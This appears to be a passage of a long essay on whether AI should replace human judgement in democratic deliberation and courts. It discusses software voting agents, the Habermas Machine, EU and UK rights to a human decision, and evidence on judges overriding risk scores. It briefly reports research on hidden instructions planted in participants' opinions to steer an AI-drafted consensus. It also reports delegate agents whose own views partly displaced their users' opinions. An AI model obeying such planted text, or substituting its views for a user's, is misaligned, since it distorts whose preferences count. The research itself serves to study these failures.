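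Citizens' assemblies are more encouraging. They bring together randomly chosen people and give them time, expert evidence and usually trained facilitators. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion, which politicians had avoided for years. It recommended a much more liberal law than many politicians expected, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. This shows that an assembly can reach a result the public will accept, although Irish opinion might have changed anyway.

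In a 2019 American experiment, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend and asked a control group the same questions. Democrats and Republicans who took part moved closer on many divisive policies and disliked each other less. However, people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusually open-minded, and the wider evidence is mixed. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, cite research in which assemblies made opinions more alike or more polarised, and decisions better or worse. The effect seems to depend a great deal on how the deliberation is organised.

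### Gains apart from a better verdict

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a free discussion that follows fair legal procedures. On this view, accuracy can't replace deliberation, because deliberating lets citizens see themselves as making the laws they must obey. They couldn't see themselves this way if a machine wrote an identical law.

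A citizen who loses a vote in a country of 60 million may not feel they had any part in writing its laws. Habermas answers that a vote only interrupts the discussion, and the losing side can reopen it and win later. This is reasonable as long as people can change the law in practice.

His argument is a much stronger case against replacing legislatures than against replacing courts, because he separates justifying a rule from applying it. If a parliament debates and passes a risk threshold for bail, a machine that applies the threshold doesn't obviously make anyone less an author of the law. But if the rule leaves a value choice open, as the ban on vehicles in the park did with the toy car, the machine would be making law that nobody had discussed.

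Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, drew on Immanuel Kant to argue that people judge well when they imagine how a matter looks from many other positions and then make up their own minds. A juror in a shoplifting case might consider the theft as the shop's owner would, and then as a mother with no money would, without adopting either opinion. Arendt thought people could do this alone, so it doesn't require a jury. But a juror whose friends all own shops will probably imagine the mother's position badly, and the eleven other jurors can correct her. A language model could also describe positions the juror had missed, but if it decided the case for her, she would have no reason to consider them or make up her own mind.

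Alexis de Tocqueville, a French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, called the jury a free school that is always open. He wasn't sure whether juries helped the people with lawsuits, but he was certain they helped the jurors. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that public duties such as jury service teach people to weigh interests other than their own.

There is some evidence that deliberating on a jury makes people more active citizens. John Gastil and colleagues matched American court records with voting records and found that people who had rarely voted before did so more often after deliberating on a criminal jury. They found no general effect for civil juries, which counts against Tocqueville's view that civil juries taught people more. Even where the benefit is real, it is a poor reason to jail someone a more accurate machine would have acquitted. The state can educate citizens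 in other ways, including through assemblies that put nobody's freedom at risk.

Appeal panels also provide a public record of disagreement. In 1942 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Betts v. Brady* that states didn't have to provide a lawyer for every poor defendant charged with a serious crime. Justice Hugo Black dissented. In 1963 the Court reversed itself in *Gideon v. Wainwright*, and Black wrote the opinion.

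A program could write an excellent dissent in every case, and lawyers might find good arguments there. But lawyers also learned from Black's dissent that a member of the Court believed the argument and would probably vote for it again, which they could not learn from a dissent that a program writes automatically. The program could partly make up for this by publishing how close it had come to the opposite result. Somebody would still need the power to adopt the dissent later, and a court that only ran the same program might never do so.

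### A software senator for every citizen

César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist, thinks democracy's main problem is a shortage of attention. In a TED talk, he pointed out that the US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in a single two-year Congress, far too many for citizens to vote on directly. He proposed giving each citizen a software agent that represents only her, so a country would have as many software senators as citizens. She would give the agent data about herself, such as her reading habits, and choose an algorithm from an open market to predict how she would vote on each bill. She could have the agent ask her before every vote or let it vote without asking.

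In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo says he doesn't want to replace existing democracies and recommends only unofficial, non-binding experiments. But if a country made the agents' votes binding, it would come close to replacing human judgement for every citizen who chose autopilot.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested the prediction step with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. Language models trained on the choices of half the volunteers predicted those of the other half from traits such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also usually did better than assuming that left-wing people always choose the left-wing candidate's proposals and right-wing people the right-wing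 candidate's.

The models had no information about the volunteer's other policy choices, so they predicted what people like her tend to want. An agent with years of her own data would probably do better, as would models newer than those in the study, which date from 2023 and 2024.

The models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, so these groups would in effect have less influence even if every agent had one vote. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time for one group and 70% for another, and 100 people in each group support a bill. The first group's agents cast 80 votes for it and 20 against, a net gain of 60. The second group's net gain is only 40, a third less.

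AI agents could debate for people as well as vote for them. Schneier, in *How AI Will Change Democracy*, imagines millions of personal AIs debating policy until they reach a consensus, though he doesn't want this to make people politically passive. Low, Duys and colleagues have built a small version, described in *Habermolt* (2026). On their public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and joins debates while she is away. It writes an opinion for her and ranks statements that the group might adopt.

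The agents gave more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they had just interviewed the user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words. This suggests that the model's own view was partly replacing the user's, although the researchers had only 33 opinions from topic interviews for comparison. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

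That figure is a problem for Hidalgo's proposal. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, his system lets people overrule a prediction of what they want, but that right protects very little if hardly anyone uses it. A citizen who leaves her agent on autopilot also misses the debate, so she learns nothing from it and has no occasion to consider anyone else's standpoint. The tally records her agent's vote, but no argument that a later parliament could take up. And if most agents run on a few similar models, millions of votes may reflect far fewer independent judgements.

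Her claim to be an author of the law would also be weak, though perhaps no weaker than that of someone who elects a representative and then ignores politics for four years. Hidalgo hopes the agents' votes would start debates among people, and he says a bill with 30% support and 45% abstaining would go back for rewriting. Both would help, but only if people did the debating and rewriting themselves. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated debates change users' own views at all.

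### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, leave the opinions and votes to people and have an AI do the drafting. They call their system the Habermas Machine. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a short opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election selects the most promising ones.
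4. The participants rank these and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the participants rank the new versions and choose between the old winner and the new one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals.

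The researchers also measured agreement within each group, as the gap between the percentages of people on each side. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, and didn't change when people only read each other's opinions. Groups converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator rather than from the AI.

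The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as those of the majority. Minorities made up 29% of groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, gave similar results over three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

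More agreement isn't always an improvement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by the critic Volpe that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. The designers' follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), partly answers this by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't believe it. It also treats the machine's statements as proposals people can reject. This is close to the partnership with AI that Hughes and Wood favour.

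People therefore keep much more of their authorship here than with Hidalgo's agents, because they write, criticise and vote for themselves, though they lose some control over which drafts they see. According to the same paper, the system may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would make their preferences count for less. Participants might also manipulate the drafting. Gudiño-Rosero studied simulated attacks in which someone hides instructions in an opinion to push an AI-written consensus in a chosen direction.

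Other benefits survive only in part when a machine drafts the group's statement. Participants get some practice in citizenship because each has to give reasons and respond to a statement that includes other people's views. But they never talk to each other, and they encounter a person who disagrees only as a clause in that statement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should instead strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The machine also doesn't check facts, so the group pools only what its members already know. And although the machine gives dissenters extra weight, it blends their objections into the common statement. If it had drafted *Betts v. Brady*, the ruling might have been slightly more favourable to poor defendants, but there might have been no separate dissent for later lawyers to cite. Publishing the criticisms next to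 the statement would mostly fix this.

Deliberation can also take place before a machine decides anything. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how patients, doctors and members of the public in the United States helped rewrite the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. The new version weighs ten variables and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. A citizens' assembly could similarly set the risk threshold for bail, with an AI mediator to save time. A machine could then apply that threshold to each defendant.

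Having an assembly choose the threshold and a machine apply it fits Habermas's distinction between justifying a rule and applying it. But people who choose a threshold in the abstract never meet the defendants it affects, whereas jurors sometimes discover from a particular defendant that a rule they supported is too harsh. The assembly could meet again every year to study a sample of the machine's cases, but by then the people in the sample would already have gone to jail.

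## Legal rights to a human decision and how human review works

Defendants would not have to wait for an assembly's yearly meeting if each of them could ask a person to look at their case. Many governments have endorsed some right of this kind, at least in ethics guidelines. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among its supporters. The paper distinguishes three versions, which would treat the shoplifter quite differently:

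- With a right to contest, the machine decides, and she can then take the decision to a human reviewer who has the final say. If the review takes a week, she may spend that week in jail even if she wins.
- With a right to opt out, she can ask for a human judge before the machine decides anything, provided somebody tells her about it in time.
- With a right to exclude machines, the law keeps them out of bail decisions altogether, whatever she would prefer.

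Huq's worry that appeals mostly help people with money and education applies to contesting and opting out, but not to exclusion. The paper raises a different problem, which affects all three versions. It isn't always clear whether a person or a machine made a decision, and it will become less clear as the two work together more closely.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As adopted, it allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

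The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an agency could have an official sign whatever the machine produces. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed a similar loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions. But banks refused loans to nearly everyone whose score was too low.

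The EU Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA, the German agency that produced the score, wouldn't have to explain it because the lender made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was calculated. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as banning automated decisions in principle, even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises such decisions must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

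Suppose a benefits agency buys fraud scores and its officials stop payments to almost everyone with a high score. The score would probably count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, even though an official signs every letter. The answer would be much less clear if officials departed from the score in three cases out of ten, because the court didn't say how often they must follow a score to rely "strongly" on it. A test based on reliance could also encourage an agency to have its officials override more scores, whether or not the overrides were justified.

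Bail falls under a separate EU directive on criminal justice, which has a similar ban and similar exceptions. The European Convention on Human Rights is a bigger obstacle to letting a program decide bail. It requires the authorities to bring an arrested person promptly before "a judge or other officer", and in *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979) the European Court of Human Rights held that this officer must personally hear the person. The case was not about machines, but a program's bail decision that a human reviewed only a week later seems unlikely to meet this requirement.

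Britain has moved towards review on request. Under the version of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) that Parliament approved in 2025, organisations may generally let a machine make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and have a person intervene if asked. A decision counts as automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", which is a better test than whether somebody signed it. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, if both houses of Parliament approve. A government that wanted to save money would have an obvious reason to choose a weak standard.

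### Rules written for courts

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. High-risk systems are legal but must meet extra requirements, including a design that lets people understand, override and stop them. According to *Recital 61* (2024) of the Act, AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The recital clearly rejects replacing judges with AI, but a recital only helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create a duty by itself.

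The requirements for court systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates that law's entry into force to 27 July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for the requirements as 2 December 2027. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and one of those sections contains the rule on human oversight. Until December 2027, European courts that use these tools will have to rely on other laws and their own policies.

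International bodies have gone further than the legislation, mostly in non-binding documents. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drawn up a binding treaty on AI. It requires countries to prevent the use of AI to undermine judicial independence or access to justice, but that provision doesn't mention a human judge. *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the organisation's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), is much more specific. Under the guidelines, people should always have effective access to a human judge, and courts should never fully automate judicial decisions. Cases about detention need "full human judicial intervention", with AI limited to technical support.

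UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, released guidelines for AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. They set out 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and the ability to audit systems, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that existing human rights law already requires access to a human judge, as part of the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. This is her interpretation, since the 1966 treaty that sets out the right requires only a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal". A supporter of replacing judges with algorithms could say that a well-protected machine would meet all three requirements. Satterthwaite also recommends that states never use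 predictive analytics as a basis for detention. This seems to rule out using the Public Safety Assessment even as advice, which would be a lot to give up if judges decide no better without it.

### What courts do and what judges say

The best-known AI judge, Estonia's "robot judge" for small claims, never existed. Press reports in 2019 said that Estonia was building one, but the country's justice ministry said in 2022 that it had neither such a project nor the ambition for one. The ministry had been looking for ways to automate parts of court procedure, such as undisputed payment orders.

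Frankfurt's local court, which hears thousands of claims from airline passengers each year, has tested a more typical system called Frauke. EU rules fix the compensation for a late flight, so the cases are very similar. Frauke picks out details such as the flight and the length of the delay and offers passages from earlier judgments, but the judge decides who wins. The European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it finds similar cases and suggests text for the final decision based on how those cases ended, because together these outputs may influence the result. A tool that only supplies wording for an outcome the judge has already chosen seems less worrying, though the two kinds of tool can be hard to tell apart in practice.

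In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed European justice systems. Of the 33 that replied, 46% reported using generative AI in courts, mostly to summarise documents and help with editing. None reported using it to estimate outcomes. But Satterthwaite points out that summaries can also affect results, because a judge may never notice evidence that the summary left out. If a program summarised the shoplifter's file and omitted the hospital letter, the judge could reach the wrong decision despite being free to decide either way.

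Courts forbid delegating decisions to AI for two reasons, only one of which depends on what AI can do. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, doesn't use AI for decisions because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. The court could drop that reason if it became convinced that newer models do reason. Canadian guidelines, described in the Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, tell judges never to delegate their authority to decide, however capable the machine. CEPEJ gives both kinds of reason for keeping AI away from constitutional questions. It thinks current systems aren't capable enough, and that even capable ones shouldn't decide, because such questions concern how citizens have chosen to govern themselves.

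Other courts have written similar limits into their own rules. The High Court of Kerala, in India, told district judges in July 2025 not to use AI to reach findings or decide cases. Paraguay's Supreme Court allows AI only as a support tool and requires courts to disclose when it has influenced a case, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

Geoffrey Vos has been more open to machine decisions than most senior judges. As Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, he said in a 2023 lecture that AI might at some stage take some very minor decisions. Parties would have to know which decisions a machine had made and always be able to appeal to a human. He doubted that people would ever accept machine decisions on intensely personal matters such as the welfare of children. His proposal would give people a right to contest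 a machine's decision, so it depends heavily on how human reviewers treat that decision.

### What judges do with an algorithm's advice

The best evidence comes from American judges who receive risk scores and make the final decision. It is relevant to human review because these judges, much like reviewers, accept or override a machine's answer.

In 2003 Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, with the aim of sending fewer low-risk offenders to prison. In a 2024 paper, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably overall. Judges often departed from the advice, and its influence declined over the years.

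Their departures followed patterns. Judges tended to be more lenient than the tool advised towards young defendants. The tool counted youth as a risk, while many judges see it as a reason for mercy or at least for reduced blame. But Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in their review. The same discretion therefore let in a consideration that critics of algorithms value and, quite possibly, a prejudice that they don't. (Facts missing from the data could explain some of the racial difference.)

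Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened in Virginia if every judge had followed the algorithm's advice. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which may be too optimistic if judges had good reasons for imprisoning some of them.

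Victoria Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges make bail decisions more accurate when they override an algorithm. They used the random assignment of cases to 62 judges to compare each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have done. In a 2023 draft, they reported that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

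The researchers then collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm hadn't used. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. With only 62 judges, the evidence suggests this explanation but doesn't establish it. The difference between judges still makes a right to contest less useful, because a defendant usually can't choose her reviewer.

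Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the randomised field trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, varying whether judges saw the tool's recommendation. Judges who saw it followed it 70% of the time, but they would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway, so the figure overstates how often they deferred to the tool. Analyses published in 2023 and 2025 found no significant difference in the judges' error rates with and without the advice.

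The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for a difference between them was roughly:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{945}} \approx 0.04$$

The trial could therefore easily have missed a change of 3 percentage points, which would affect 300 people in a county with 10,000 defendants. Its results do make a large effect unlikely. The tool alone made more errors than unaided judges, so if judges had followed it blindly, their decisions would probably have been visibly worse, and they weren't.

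Weaker studies suggest larger benefits. A 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that would reduce the share to about 39%. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and places that adopt such tools are often trying to jail fewer people in other ways too.

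### Automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't show judges relying too much on algorithms. This is a problem for critics who treat automation bias as inevitable, though the bias is well documented in other fields.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it missed only 3% of the same problems. People can also act on a false alarm or accept a wrong answer when the correct information is in front of them.

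Expertise makes people less likely to follow an algorithm's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

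Judges may resist risk scores because a score is a number on a form with no argument behind it, and a judge who has just met the defendant probably already has an opinion. A language model's draft ruling may be harder to resist because it gives reasons for its conclusion and looks finished. We can't infer from the Virginia and Wisconsin results how often judges will sign such drafts unread. Because of this risk, CEPEJ recommends that designers not try to make court systems as persuasive as possible. When Satterthwaite wrote in 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan was comparing judges with and without a tool called JudgeGPT. Courts need this kind of evidence before they adopt drafting tools widely.

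### Whether review can do its job

Even a reviewer without automation bias can do harm. Let $m$ be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, $c$ the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Reviewing every case reduces errors only if:

$$c \times m > w \times (1-m)$$

For review to reduce errors when the machine is wrong in 20% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 decisions from the machine with the 5% error rate and catches 30 of its 50 mistakes. Overturning 4% of the 950 correct decisions would add 38 new mistakes, more than the reviewer caught. Reviewing a more accurate machine therefore takes more discernment, and the reviewer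 sees fewer mistakes to learn from.

Checking also takes time. Satterthwaite calls verification a myth in many settings, because a judge can't look inside an opaque system, and repeating its work by hand would cancel the saving that justified buying it. The VICTOR system sorts appeals to Brazil's Supreme Court in a couple of seconds each, while a person needs about 44 minutes. A reviewer who spent 2 minutes on each appeal would still save most of that time but couldn't read everything the person used to read.

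Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, made the broadest objection in 2022, after examining 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that promising a human check makes matters worse by helping governments justify adopting flawed systems. The *Loomis* case is a plausible example. The court allowed a secret risk score partly because the judge kept his discretion, although nobody could show whether the score had swayed him.

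Green's argument doesn't show that people are better off without review. A housing programme rejected Catherine Taylor over a false record, and she got help only because an official looked into it. Green's main proposal is to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public scrutiny. This is sensible for a bail algorithm, but a supporter of machines could fairly ask for the same evidence about human magistrates, who were never tested this way before taking up their posts.

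Critics of machine judges also want things other than accuracy, and human review provides some of them better than others. A defendant gets the hearing Fuller described if she can contest the decision before someone who listens and has the power to release her. If the reviewer only reads and signs the machine's draft, no person has weighed her case, which was Susienka's concern. The much larger number of defendants who never ask for a review get neither a hearing nor a person who weighs their case. Pakistan's Supreme Court, quoted by Satterthwaite, wrote in 2025 that legitimacy comes from the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". A court could create that belief with a reviewer who only seemed attentive, so this standard protects perceived legitimacy more than it protects the defendant.

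Human review may even distort accountability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A magistrate with 2 minutes per case would be in this position. Her signature would seem to close the responsibility gap, while the people who set the 2-minute limit would escape attention.

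### Losing the skill to disagree

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has warned that judicial skills decay if judges don't use them. This would gradually undermine every form of human review, because a reviewer who can no longer decide a case alone can't tell when the algorithm's decision is bad.

There is little direct evidence on whether judges lose skill when they rely on AI, but a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists, doctors who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer, is worrying. Before their clinics introduced an AI that highlights such growths, the doctors found at least one in about 28% of examinations. A few months after it was introduced, they found one in about 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't randomised and the patients may have differed, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a quicker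 and more visual skill than weighing a defence. Legal reasoning might fade more slowly, but the loss might also be harder to notice.

Satterthwaite adds that the law itself could suffer, because systems that learn from past cases tend to give the usual answer. Judges from common law countries told her they feared that the law would stop developing. Courts could then be left with bad rules, such as the old rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. To change such a rule, somebody needs the practice and confidence to say that a settled answer is wrong.

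One remedy is to send a random share of cases to human judges from the start. With 100,000 bail cases a year, a 5% share would give judges 5,000 decisions to practise on and allow a comparison of machines and people on similar defendants. But if judges err in 10% of cases and the machine in 5%, this would cause about 250 extra mistakes a year, affecting people who didn't volunteer. Using only defendants who opt for a human would avoid that unfairness, but they might differ from other defendants, which would spoil the comparison.

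### Keeping the reviewer independent

A court can also have the judge make a provisional decision before seeing the program's. In the shoplifter's case, the judge would write down "release" or "jail" with a short reason before opening the program's answer. This would address the concern raised about the Los Angeles pilot that a draft could sway judges who haven't yet done their own analysis. It would also keep judges using their skills.

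Experiments with ordinary people give this design some support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared interfaces that only explained an AI's advice with interfaces that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the advice. People who had to think first followed wrong advice less often. They also disliked the designs that helped most, so busy judges might look for ways around them.

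Deciding before seeing an algorithm's advice could make people too reluctant to change their minds. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues on predicting reoffending, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. If the advice is good, most of its value is lost. A court could ask for a second look, perhaps from another judge, whenever the judge and the algorithm disagree. At the rate of agreement in the Wisconsin trial, that would mean reconsidering about three cases in ten.

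Courts could also test reviewers. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners are paying attention. A court shouldn't plant false advice in a real defendant's case, but it could give judges old files, some with altered recommendations, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly reject. A court needs both counts to know whether review reduces mistakes.

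Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the algorithm. According to Satterthwaite, courts in China use AI tools to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform. CEPEJ recommends that judges be able to refuse AI suggestions altogether and not have to justify departing from them. This protects their independence but could make it harder to tell which departures are mistakes, and Angelova's results suggest that many are. Judges could instead give reasons for every decision, whether or not it matched the algorithm's, and researchers could compare the two afterwards.

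Having the judge decide first saves almost no time. That is realistic for bail hearings in a well-staffed court, but much less so in Brazil, where more than 80 million cases await judgment. A court with that backlog might reasonably let a machine settle undisputed payment orders, with a person available on request, and use the time saved for hearings where someone could go to jail.
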